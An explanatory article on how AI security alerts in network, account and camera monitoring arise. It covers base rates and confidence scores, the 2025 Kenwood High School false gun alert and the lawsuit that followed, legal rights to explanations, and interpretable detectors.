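# Explaining which behavioural indicators triggered an AI security alert, and separating observed behaviour from algorithmic inference

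## How a recorded event becomes an AI security alert

A security alert is a message from a detection system that prompts a person or another system to look at something or act on it. In an AI security alert, software that has learned from past data picks out a few events from a very large number of recorded ones. It uses behavioural indicators, which are actions or patterns that its designers treat as signs of a threat, such as an unusual number of downloads. The alert mixes what a sensor or log recorded with what the software or its designers concluded about it. Staff deciding whether to lock an account or send a guard need to know which is which, but the wording of the alert often makes it hard to tell.

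AI security alerts arise in three main settings. In network and computer monitoring, software watches connections, logins and running programs for signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins from one address. Staff account monitoring, known as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), uses much of the same data to look for people who misuse legitimate access or strangers who have taken over an employee's account. Camera monitoring detects people and vehicles in video and raises an alarm when, for example, one of them crosses a line or stays somewhere too long. Alerts about computers and accounts usually go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that checks and acts on an organisation's cyber security alerts. Camera alarms go to a guard or a control room.

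Most alerts are not linked to real attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite practitioner reports of large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. They also cite measurements from one large security operations center, where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. If nothing else is known about an alert in a center like that, it almost certainly has a harmless cause.

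### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The monitoring platform described in *Trackly* (2026) compares the places and times of two logins and flags the account if the implied travel speed exceeds 1,000 km/h. Rules can also award points. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures a more elaborate model against a points system. The system's example weights are 0.15 for a resource the account rarely uses, 0.2 for a rare service, 0.1 for a rare type of event and 0.05 for unusual client software. Errors add 0.1 or 0.2, and a burst of more than 50 events in five minutes adds 0.2. The system reports any event that scores at least 0.5, so the four unusual features together are enough without an error or burst.

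That points system already uses a technique from another kind of detector, which compares current behaviour with a baseline of past or peer behaviour. A baseline detector needs a history but no examples of attacks, and it responds to departures from that history whatever their cause.

A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from examples that people or rules have labelled, and it outputs a category. The camera software of Axis, a maker of network cameras, sorts moving objects into humans and vehicles. For logins, *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that assigns unusual activity to categories such as brute force (guessing passwords in bulk) or reconnaissance, or leaves it uncategorised. It worked fairly well on artificial attacks inserted into real traffic, scoring 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But when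 the team withheld a category from training, the classifier left most of the activity uncategorised for one such category and little of it for the others, so it assigned much of the unfamiliar activity to categories it had been trained on.

The newest kind of detector is a language model that reads a description of the activity and writes a verdict. *ProvAgent* (2026) gives one such model a single suspect item from a map of system activity, along with the most similar known item and a set of benign peers. The model must answer ANOMALY or BENIGN, cite concrete operations, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. It writes that number as part of its answer, and the number isn't calculated from how often such answers turn out to be right.

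### From sensor to message

In an invented example, an account downloads 480 files from a company's document store, starting at 02:10 one night. During its baseline period, the account downloaded a mean of 120 files a night, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 60. The downloads go to a range of internet addresses that the account has never used. A detector gives the night a score of 0.91, which is above the alert threshold of 0.75, so an analyst receives a message labelled "possible data theft".

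**The sensor** here is the document store's logging function, which records that the server delivered a file to a logged-in session. It cannot record who was at the keyboard, why they wanted the file or what they did with it afterwards.

**The log entry** stores what the sensor registered. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines a log as a record of events and an event as an "observable occurrence" in a computing asset. A typical entry holds a time, an account name, an action, a file name and an address. Readers are most likely to read too much into the account name. It identifies the credentials in use, so a thief with the right password produces the same entry as the employee. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* warns that some apps also perform activities that the log records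 as a user's own.

**The derived measure** is the count of 480. No single log entry contains it, but anyone with the log can repeat the count. It depends on choices about what to count and over what period, so counting per hour or per folder would give different numbers from the same entries. Measures like this become the detector's inputs, which engineers call features.

**The comparison with a baseline** measures how far the event is from normal. The z-score, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is (480 − 120) / 60 = 6. If nightly downloads followed the bell curve, a night this far above the mean would occur about once in a billion. Downloads seldom follow that curve, because most people have a few very busy nights. For this reason, when Ghantasala and colleagues compare a user with others in the same role, they replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation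 with a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely change. What counts as normal also depends on several other choices in their design. The baseline covers 14 days by default and excludes previously flagged events until someone resolves them. For a new user, the share of the baseline that comes from the user's own history is n / (n + κ), where n is the number of the user's events and κ is a constant that the designers choose. The rest comes from the user's role. If κ is 100 and the user has only 25 recorded events, four-fifths of the baseline for "normal for this user" comes from colleagues in the same role.

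**The score** combines all the features into one number. Ghantasala and colleagues use an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits past events at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to isolate each event. Unusual events need fewer splits. The score is 2 to the power −h/c, where h is the event's average number of splits and c is a normalising constant, about 10.2 when each tree uses 256 events. If the invented detector worked this way, 0.91 would mean that random splitting isolated the night after about 1.4 splits on average, not that there was a 91% chance of theft. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* also ties the company's "Investigation Priority Score" to rarity, through the probability of a given user performing a given activity. How well rarity identifies attacks has to be tested, and the results can be disappointing.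 On real intrusions by a hired test team, the detector of Ghantasala and colleagues ranked a random attack event above a random normal one 73% of the time, compared with 76% for two much simpler methods.

**The threshold** determines which scores raise an alert, and it depends partly on factors unrelated to the account. Where confirmed attacks are scarce, Ghantasala and colleagues set it by how many alerts staff can review. If analysts can review 50 alerts a day and the system scores 100,000 items, they set the threshold so that only the top 0.05% raise alerts. If the company then hires more analysts, some behaviour that raised no alert last month will raise one. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) also gives each employee a "trust score". The threshold is lower for less trusted employees, and earlier alerts affect it whether they were true or false. The same behaviour can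 therefore raise an alert for one employee and not for another.

**The label** gives the unusual event a name. An anomaly score doesn't include one, so the name comes from elsewhere, often from a person who chose it long before the event. In Ghantasala and colleagues' design, experts study past outliers and write rules that map them to threat categories. Commercial products may come with the mapping already made. For example, Microsoft lists a detection for unusually high download volumes in Sentinel, its system for collecting and analysing logs. It assigns the detection the tactic "Exfiltration", meaning data theft, before any customer has switched it on. A rule template in Microsoft's *Threat protection policies* detects many downloads in a short time and is titled "Detect mass download (data exfiltration)". Microsoft's investigation guide also classifies its alert for unusual downloads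 as exfiltration, but lists backup synchronisation and ordinary heavy use among the possible causes.

**The message** is what staff see: a headline, perhaps a severity, and a few details. Its wording, too, may have been written in advance. In Axis' control-room software, the administrator who sets up an alarm types the title and description that the operator will read when it goes off. If the message says "Intruder at loading bay", the word "intruder" is the administrator's guess, made during setup, about what would trigger the alarm. The analyst or guard uses this text for triage, the first quick decision to dismiss, investigate or escalate.

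### Four levels of statement

The steps above produce four kinds of statement. A **recorded observation** is what a sensor or log stored. A **derived measure** is a value that a fixed procedure computes from recorded observations. A **model inference** is an output that a detector produces from its inputs, such as a score or a class. An **interpretation** is a statement about meaning or intent that goes beyond the score.

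| Statement in the invented example | Level | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| From 02:10 the store delivered named files to sessions of this account, at these addresses | Recorded observation | The individual log entries |
| The night's total is 480 files | Derived measure | A count of the entries |
| The usual mean is 120 and the standard deviation 60, so z = 6 | Derived measure | Arithmetic on entries from the baseline period |
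| The account has never used this address range | Derived measure | A search of stored history, valid only for the period searched |
| The night scores 0.91 | Model inference | The detector's combination of its features |
| The threshold is 0.75 | Recorded observation | A stored setting, which is evidence about the detector and none about the account |
| The night warrants an alert | Model inference | The score exceeds the setting |
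| "Possible data theft" | Interpretation | A name that a person or a rule attached to this type of anomaly |

A derived measure is right if the log entries are sound and the arithmetic is correct, but an inference can still be wrong under those conditions. The count of 480 is therefore a derived measure, as is the z-score if it is read only as a distance from a particular mean.

The score is harder to classify as observation or inference, because a detector is also a procedure and will usually return 0.91 again for the same inputs. The system can log as fact that the detector output 0.91. Taking that score to mean that the night's activity is unusual enough to matter is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the software works perfectly.

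Small changes in wording also move a statement from one level to another. "The account downloaded 480 files" is close to what the log recorded. "The employee downloaded 480 files" adds a claim about who was using the account, and "the employee took 480 files" adds a claim about purpose. The word "possible" in the label makes the claim of theft less certain, but it is still an interpretation.

Camera alerts involve inference sooner. A classifier has to label a patch of moving pixels as human before the system can produce its first usable number. If an alarm then reports that a person stayed in a yard for 40 seconds, a simple timer measured how long an object inferred to be a person was there. Axis warns that a small van emerging from behind a wall can be mistaken for a person because it looks tall and narrow from that angle. The software also uses the position of a person's feet to determine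 whether they are inside an area, and it assumes a position if something hides the feet. Axis' *Object detection explained* also distinguishes between detecting an object, classifying it, describing its attributes (clothing colour, a bag) and identifying it.

### Inferences already in the record

Both logs and alerts can contain a mix of observations and inferences.

The country of a login is the inference most commonly mistaken for an observation. Computers exchange internet addresses, and software finds the country by looking up the address in a database that assigns one location to each block of addresses. Microsoft stores the address, the country ("enriched from IP address") and an anomaly score between 0 and 10 in separate fields of the same Sentinel table. All three look like observed data to an analyst. Although the lookup is a fixed procedure, it fails the test above because the country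 can be wrong even when the address is correct and the lookup works properly.

How often this happens depends on whether the database is used to find a country or a more exact location. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four providers against 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. Each provider named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases, but the median distance error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile ones. The test excluded addresses that appeared at several sites, to remove shared addresses and virtual private networks (VPNs), services that route a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else. Both are common in offices, and Microsoft lists an unrecognised VPN among the innocent causes of its "impossible travel" alert, so country errors are probably more frequent in security work than in this test. Location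 errors also affect later calculations. If a database misplaces one of two logins by 200 km and the logins are ten minutes apart, the implied speed is 1,200 km/h even if the user has not moved, which is enough to trigger the rule in *Trackly*.

A log line can also contain a suspicion. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a study of what SOC analysts want from explanations, includes a five-line sample log. The first three lines record one user's attempts to log in through a VPN, two failures and then a success. The fourth records the start of a 10 MB transfer between two addresses. The fifth has the same fields, a size of 50 MB, and the words "Suspected large transfer". The addresses and the size are observations, but "large" implies a comparison with some limit that the line omits. Since the size is known, "suspected" must refer to something else, presumably the transfer's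 purpose, and some upstream tool added the word. Scarfone and Souppaya treat such entries as ordinary, describing security software logs as containing both routine events and "possible malicious activity". If a second detector takes such a line as input, its alert may list the log as evidence for a suspicion that came from another detector, and an analyst may count the same suspicion as two separate findings.

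Axis cameras can draw a box around each object detected in the video, red for a human and blue for a vehicle. When this setting is on, the boxes become a permanent part of the recording, so anyone who reviews the footage sees the classifier's classifications along with the scene.

### Events that nobody recorded

An alert depends as much on what is missing from a record as on what it contains. The statement that an account has "never used" an address range means only that a search of a limited period found no such use. For its "first time" flags, Microsoft looks back 180 days for an app or a resource, 90 for a country and 30 for a browser, a device or an internet provider. An employee who connects from abroad only during a family visit each December will therefore be flagged every year, because the previous visit was more than 90 days ago.

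A change in logging can also look like a change in behaviour. Suppose that the store in the invented example logged only every second download during the baseline period. The account's true mean was then 240 files and its standard deviation 120, so the 480 files from the night in question, now fully logged, are 2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 6. The account did nothing very unusual, and only appeared to because someone had repaired the logging. Missing data can also count against a user. Ghantasala and colleagues give missing attributes a value of their own, on the reasonable ground that a login which doesn't identify its software may be informative, but this means a fault in data collection can affect the score.

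Other gaps can keep activity from raising an alert at all. For Windows computers, Microsoft lists five types of event that Sentinel's behaviour analytics examines: successful logins, failed logins, logins with explicitly supplied credentials, the granting of special privileges, and the start of a new process. The list does not include copying a file to a memory stick. Several of Microsoft's detections also raise no alert about new locations during an account's first seven days. An intruder may also switch the recording off. Microsoft has a separate alert for suspicious changes to CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud, because operational changes made after someone disables it leave no entry there, which makes the absence of entries weak evidence that nothing happened.

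Axis states that a person must fill at least 4% of the image height for a camera to detect them, and recommends 8%. The object must also move within the scene for at least two seconds, and fog or poor light can delay or prevent detection. When the alarm starts the recording, the footage includes earlier moments only if someone has set the camera to keep a buffer. Axis advises against starting recordings from a time-in-area alarm with a limit above 30 seconds, because a buffer that long is hard to arrange. An alarm can therefore go off because a person stayed in a yard for two minutes, with no footage of how they came in.

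## What security staff need to know about an alert

### The Kenwood High School alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three other students waited for a ride home from football practice. The school district runs its camera footage through Omnilert, a commercial system that searches images for guns. Allen later told The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, that several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the Doritos bag.

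Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times. Omnilert issued its alert at 19:04. By 19:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 19:17 the school's principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 19:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

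At 19:04 there was only a model inference that Omnilert's monitoring staff had agreed with. Software had scored an object in an image as enough like a gun to pass a threshold. The report that reached the patrol officer read like a witness's observation of someone armed. The word "suspicious" had no basis in the detector, since the district stresses that Omnilert's alerts concern objects and not individuals. The officer could not tell from the phrase that the report began with software, or that three people whose job was to check it had found no threat. The timeline doesn't show who chose the words. At least one officer may have known more than the phrase conveyed. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of a later lawsuit, reports that an officer told the students after the search that "it's the Omnilert".

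Omnilert's description of its own product also fails to separate what the algorithm infers from what is actually there. The company writes, "Once a gun is detected, it sends an alert", and anyone who takes that sentence literally will assume that every alert means a gun.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how a cancelled alert could still bring the police. According to the inspector general's report, quoted in The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which a user could overlook while zooming in on a phone this way. Only the alert was passed on, and the principal did not notice the cancellation until after speaking with police, who had by then cleared the grounds. WMAR's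 *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* adds the report's finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

### Disputed accounts of the trigger

There are three accounts of why the software mistook a bag for a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it, and told the Banner that the image still looks like a gun to most people. The inspector general wrote that the system had not detected a bag of chips as a threat, and that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". The report describes an unidentified item near the hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle. BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon* repeats Allen's statement to a television station that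 he was holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". Police showed Allen the image, and he told the Banner that it looked like a bag of chips and in no way like a gun.

The accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the inspector general also named the object's reflective properties, which is close to the company's point about lighting. Everyone mentions how Allen held the bag.

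The three accounts also mix descriptions of the image with claims about the software. Anyone who has the image can check whether an item stuck out past the fingers, but looking at the image cannot settle whether the position of the hand caused the alert. A person who points to the gun-like part of a picture is reporting what might fool a person, which may not be what affected the detector's score. To learn what did, someone would have to alter the image, for instance by painting out the bag or removing the glare, and run the detector again. None of the accounts mentions such a test. The remedy depends on the cause, because moving a lamp or a camera might fix glare, while confusion about hands probably calls for more training images of people holding harmless things at the hip.

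The four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes that this played a part. The inspector general found that the system "did not show any bias", and the Banner explains that the software doesn't use race or gender and analyses only a moving object. That describes what the software is meant to respond to. A comparison of error rates is needed to tell whether it raises false alerts more often for some groups.

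### Why 90% confidence is not a 90% chance

On 17 November 2026 the students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students' lawyers summarise the complaint in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). It alleges that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error, that more than ten minutes after the cancellation the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that police stopped and searched the students unlawfully. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's charge that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. No court has tested these claims. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting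 a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaint alleges that the software flagged the bag as a gun with 90% confidence. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's press release announcing the suit, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), describes this as "a 90% probability of a gun being on campus". The confidence score is the detector's output, and it could be the probability that a gun was present only if nine in ten alerts with that score turned out to involve guns.

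The inspector general's figures make that very unlikely. As Matthews reports them, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures describe the same period, then of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police. Alerts with a score of 90% may well be right more often than the rest, but the published figures don't separate alerts by score. The complaint describes the same finding as more than 99% false positives, which overstates the error rate because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

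Few alerts turn out to be real incidents, mostly because real incidents are rare. For example, the invented download detector from the previous section might examine 100,000 account-days (one account watched for one day), 10 of which involve real theft. It would raise an alert on 90% of the thefts and, wrongly, on 0.5% of the harmless days.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 9 | 1 | 10 |
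| Harmless | about 500 | about 99,490 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 99,491 | 100,000 |

Nine of about 509 alerts, or 1.8%, are real. The detector is good by most standards, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless days, and there are so many of these that it produces about 500 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would still leave about 50 false alarms, and 15% of the alerts would be real.

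Only nine of these alerts are thefts, so a score of 0.91 could mean a 91% chance of theft for at most nine or ten of them. A company can check how its scores relate to outcomes by reviewing old alerts, but if it sees ten thefts in 100,000 account-days, it will need a long history to get a reliable answer.

The same calculation in odds shows how much further evidence can change the chance of theft. Before the alert, the odds of theft on a given account-day are about 1 to 10,000. An alert is 180 times as likely on a day with a theft as on a harmless day (90% divided by 0.5%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 56. Suppose the analyst then phones the account's owner, who denies having worked that night. If analysts hear such a denial after 80% of thefts and 4% of harmless alerts, it multiplies the odds by another 20, raising the chance of theft from under 2% to about 26%.

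This multiplication works only for evidence the detector hasn't already used. If unfamiliar addresses were among the detector's features, an analyst who finds them in the log and treats them as confirmation has counted them twice. With a list of the indicators behind an alert, staff can see which evidence the detector used and look elsewhere for new evidence.

### What staff do with specific indicators

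An analyst can't check an alert that gives only the label "possible data theft" and a score of 0.91. With the description "480 files from 02:10, to addresses this account has never used", the analyst can look up the specific log entries, address range and hour. For a camera alert, the source to check is the image. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers looked at it and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Omnilert's staff had also seen an image but passed the alert on, so access to the source makes an error easier to catch but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

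Security staff checking an alert mostly look for an innocent cause. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European SOC 30 minutes to judge six cases from the centre's recent alarms. In one case, an internal machine had been probing the ports of other machines, as an intruder does when looking for a way in. It had produced 2,034 logged events and 15 alerts in four hours. The alarm included the machine's address, which the company's equipment register listed as a scanner that looks for security weaknesses on a schedule. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, and eight gave the right reason. In another case, developers' ordinary traffic had set off alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it harmless, but only one could say why.

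Over all six cases the analysts made 72 decisions. Sixty were correct, but only 22 of those came with a correct explanation. The 60 correct decisions are weak evidence that staff manage well enough without reasons, because four of the six cases were harmless and an analyst who dismissed every alert would have been right two times in three. The alarms also came from the centre's ordinary rules, not from a learned detector, so the reasons should have been comparatively easy to find. Analysts often complained afterwards of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the equipment register. This is a good argument for putting the main indicators and their sources in the alert itself, since analysts under time pressure can easily miss information that is several screens away. The study covers a single SOC and allowed only five minutes a case, so its percentages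 may not hold elsewhere.

Indicators also help staff match the response to the evidence. If a company locked the account after each of the 509 alerts above, it would stop nine thefts and interrupt harmless work about 500 times. Calling the account's owner, or watching the account more closely for an hour, is much less disruptive when the alert is wrong. In Charles County, Maryland, which also uses Omnilert, alerts go only to the school district's security team. Its director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner that the team reviews them before involving the police, and that he can usually send the principal a picture, ask who the student is and contact the parents, for example about a toy weapon. That response depends on knowing that the alert concerns an object in a student's hand. Baltimore County's police, by contrast, were told of a suspicious person with a weapon. They said their officers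 had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time", which may be fair to the officers.

Whoever makes the first decision about an alert usually has to brief someone else, and it is easy to pass on a label instead of a reason. When Moosmann and colleagues graded their analysts' explanations, they rejected some that only repeated the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet". They also rejected the explanation that a security tool had recognised a file as malicious, because that would be true of any alert from the tool. One explanation they accepted for the same file was that it was a script from a web browser, which is not much longer but gives the next analyst something to check.

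Finally, staff who know which indicators triggered an alert can tell the detector's owners what to fix. "False alarm" covers two different faults. The detector may misidentify what it observes, such as mistaking a bag for a gun, or it may correctly find what it was designed to detect when the cause is harmless, as with the scheduled scan. Researchers call the second kind a benign trigger, and Moosmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which most alarms were of this kind. More training examples may fix the first fault but won't fix the second, because the scan really does look like an attack. The remedy there is to configure the system to recognise the scanning machine. If an analyst closes both alerts as "false positives", the engineers can't tell which remedy to use.

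### What analysts say they need

Analysts were asking for the reasons behind alerts before the current generation of AI tools arrived. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed SOC staff about their alarms and concluded that a good alarm should be reliable, explainable and accompanied by context. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) found that security tools based on machine learning often lacked explanations with enough context to act on.

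Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals about explanations and interviewed 24. Of those interviewed, nine did first-line triage, eleven responded to incidents and four hunted for threats or held other senior roles. The interviewees mostly preferred indicators and next steps to explanations of how the model worked. One said, "I'd focus on the indicators, like where the email came from", and added that explanations of the algorithm slowed the work down. Another would not look at detailed feature scores first. Time pressure explains much of this. They cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day for a SOC, 62% of which staff ignore.

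The interviewees were open to numbers, but a manager said that a percentage would mean more with context about how the system had generated it, such as the log data or past incidents behind a 92% confidence. Others trusted an alert more when it included their own organisation's history, for example that a user had never opened a certain resource at that hour. Preferences also varied by job. First-line analysts wanted a few lines, incident responders wanted to see how several alerts were related, and senior analysts wanted to see the model's internals and its uncertainty. One interviewee valued feature scores because they made it possible to alter particular inputs and test how robust the detector was.

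The study's most striking claim is that analysts were "consistently willing" to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and had evidence behind them. The published findings support this mainly with one analyst's remark that extra information which was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that experience with the tool would show when to doubt it. The remark is more about the accuracy of the added information than that of the alerts. If the willingness is as general as the study suggests, it also carries a risk, because a convincing explanation of a wrong alert could lead an analyst to act on it. Analysts' preferences also don't show how well they make decisions. The study recruited partly by having participants pass on the invitation, which tends to favour people with good professional networks.

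Explanations that give analysts more context can also reintroduce inference. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the kind of account analysts want with three log lines from one computer. In order, the lines record a failed password for the account "admin", the same account switching to full administrator rights, and an outgoing connection made with a general-purpose networking tool. Their example explanation describes these as "brute-force access", followed by a gain in privileges and "potential data exfiltration". But one failed password is not a brute-force attack, and the lines show no successful login from the address that failed. The third line does not record how much data, if any, was sent. The explanation also files the sequence under a catalogue entry for the Windows command shell, although the programs in the log are Unix tools. The explanation may still be right, and it is easier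 to read than the log, but an analyst who receives only the explanation cannot see that two of its three steps are guesses.

### Legal duties to give reasons

Security analysts need to separate what was observed from what was inferred, much as police officers in the United States must when they justify stopping someone. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective had watched two men repeatedly walk past the same shop window, look in and confer. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped and searched them. The Supreme Court upheld the search, but it required officers to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion, not just a hunch. The detective could list what he had seen, and a judge could then assess whether his conclusion followed from it.

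Later cases deal with second-hand reports. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. The police searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the caller's accurate description of the man did not show a good basis for the claim about the gun. The Court also declined to relax the rule for firearms. At Kenwood the report came from a known principal, which makes it stronger than an anonymous call. But *United States v. Hensley* (1985) lets officers act on another police department's bulletin only if the people who issued it had sufficient grounds. If a court applied that reasoning here, it would look past the words "suspicious person with a weapon" to what the school's officer and the principal had, which was an image and an alert that the district had cancelled.

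Some of the closest rulings on automated alerts concern systems that locate gunshots by sound. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving the place where one such system, ShotSpotter, had reported shots. The court relied on the alert together with other circumstances, including emergency calls, and did not hold that an alert alone would be enough. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law takes a firmer position on cameras, arguing that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search, that officers should have individual grounds for each person they stop, and that dispatchers should tell officers when a report began with an AI alert. Individual grounds matter at Kenwood because the alert concerned an object in one student's hand, while the complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four.

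Under the EU's data protection regulation, someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which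 then weighs the interests on each side.

Although the case concerned credit, the rule isn't limited to it. The rule may apply even when a security team's alerts only advise the person making the decision. In the earlier *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relies heavily on it. A security score could be treated the same way if an employer suspends staff more or less automatically when the score passes a threshold. National laws can restrict the right, for instance to protect criminal investigations.

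Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, and it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The list includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could cover some monitoring of staff accounts. A camera system that detects guns without identifying people doesn't obviously fit any item on the list.

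These rights belong to the employee or the student, but staff cannot pass on reasons they never received. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the staff overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide to disregard it. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including this one, to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is debatable whether anyone can use it before then.

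## Detectors whose reasons can be read directly

Some detectors are simple enough that anyone with the log and the detector's settings can repeat the calculation and see why the alert occurred. A full explanation includes the condition the detector checks, the value it found and the threshold. If the detector compares that value with past behaviour, the explanation also includes whose behaviour that was and the period it covered.

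### Rules, baselines, rarity scores and trees

A fixed rule needs no comparison group. In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov wrote one for Suricata, a widely used program that checks network traffic against rules. The rule raises an alert when one address sends more than 50 connection requests within a second, which can be a sign of port probing. The alert contained a time, a title, a category, a priority and two addresses with port numbers. It left out the number of requests, so an analyst would need the traffic record to learn whether there were 51 or 5,000. The title was "Reconnaissance with nmap's SYN SCAN", but the rule doesn't check whether the requests came from nmap, which is one particular scanning tool.

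Baseline detectors compare activity with a typical level instead of a fixed limit. SmiKar Software, a small vendor whose Burrow product monitors Microsoft accounts, gives a sample alert line in *Reading the Evidence Box (Deterministic vs AI)*: "distinct_files spiked: today=576 vs typical day=33 (17x)". For one of its detections, the typical day is a median. The line omits the length of the baseline period, the ratio needed for an alert, and how much the daily count normally varies. A count 17 times the typical value is less remarkable for someone whose days range from 5 files to 500.

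An event's rarity score is −log₂ p, where p is its share of comparable past events. An event that occurred half the time scores 1, and one that occurred once in 1,024 times scores 10. Because the score is a logarithm, the scores of independent events can be added. Two independent one-in-32 events score 5 each and 10 together, the same as a single one-in-1,024 event. When the events tend to occur together, the sum overstates how rare the combination is.

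An event that has never occurred has a p of zero and an infinite score. Designers can avoid this by including the new event in the count of past events. A new address range then scores 10 for an account with 1,023 earlier logins, but only 6 for an account with 63, because the first account has a longer history. An explanation should therefore give the score along with the counts used to calculate it.

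A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The path through the tree explains the result, but not every question on it necessarily affected whether there was an alert. For example, a tree might check the number of files, then the address range, then the hour, with the last question only separating urgent alerts from ordinary ones. A different hour would still have led to an alert, but an analyst can find this out only by following the other branch.

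For the invented download case, with limits chosen for illustration, the explanations might look like this:

| Detector | Condition for an alert | Value found | Comparison group and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | More than 400 files in a night | 480 | None |
| Baseline | More than 4 standard deviations above the mean | 6 | The account's own nights in the baseline period |
| Rarity score | Address range scores at least 8 | 10 | The account's last 1,023 logins |
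| Decision tree | More than 400 files and a new address range | 480, new | None for the count; the account's login history for the addresses |

### Contributing and necessary indicators

Detectors that add up points make it easy to test what each indicator did. Suppose that the download detector gives 40 points for volume, 30 for the new address range and 10 for the hour, and raises an alert at 70 or more. The night scores 80. Subtracting each indicator in turn gives:

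| Indicator removed | Points left | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (40) | 40 | No |
| New address range (30) | 50 | No |
| Hour (10) | 70 | Yes |

All three indicators contributed to the score, but only the volume and the address range were necessary for the alert. If the analyst learns that the employee was on an approved night shift, that explains the hour, but the alert still stands. If the new addresses turn out to belong to the company's new VPN, the remaining points would not have raised an alert. The hour would also be necessary if the rule required more than 70 points for an alert.

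Sometimes no single indicator is necessary. If an unfamiliar browser adds 30 points, the night scores 110, and removing any one of the four indicators leaves at least 70, which still reaches the threshold. The indicators all contributed to the alert, so the explanation has to list the smallest combinations that reach the threshold. In this case, they are volume with the address range, volume with the browser, and the three indicators other than volume.

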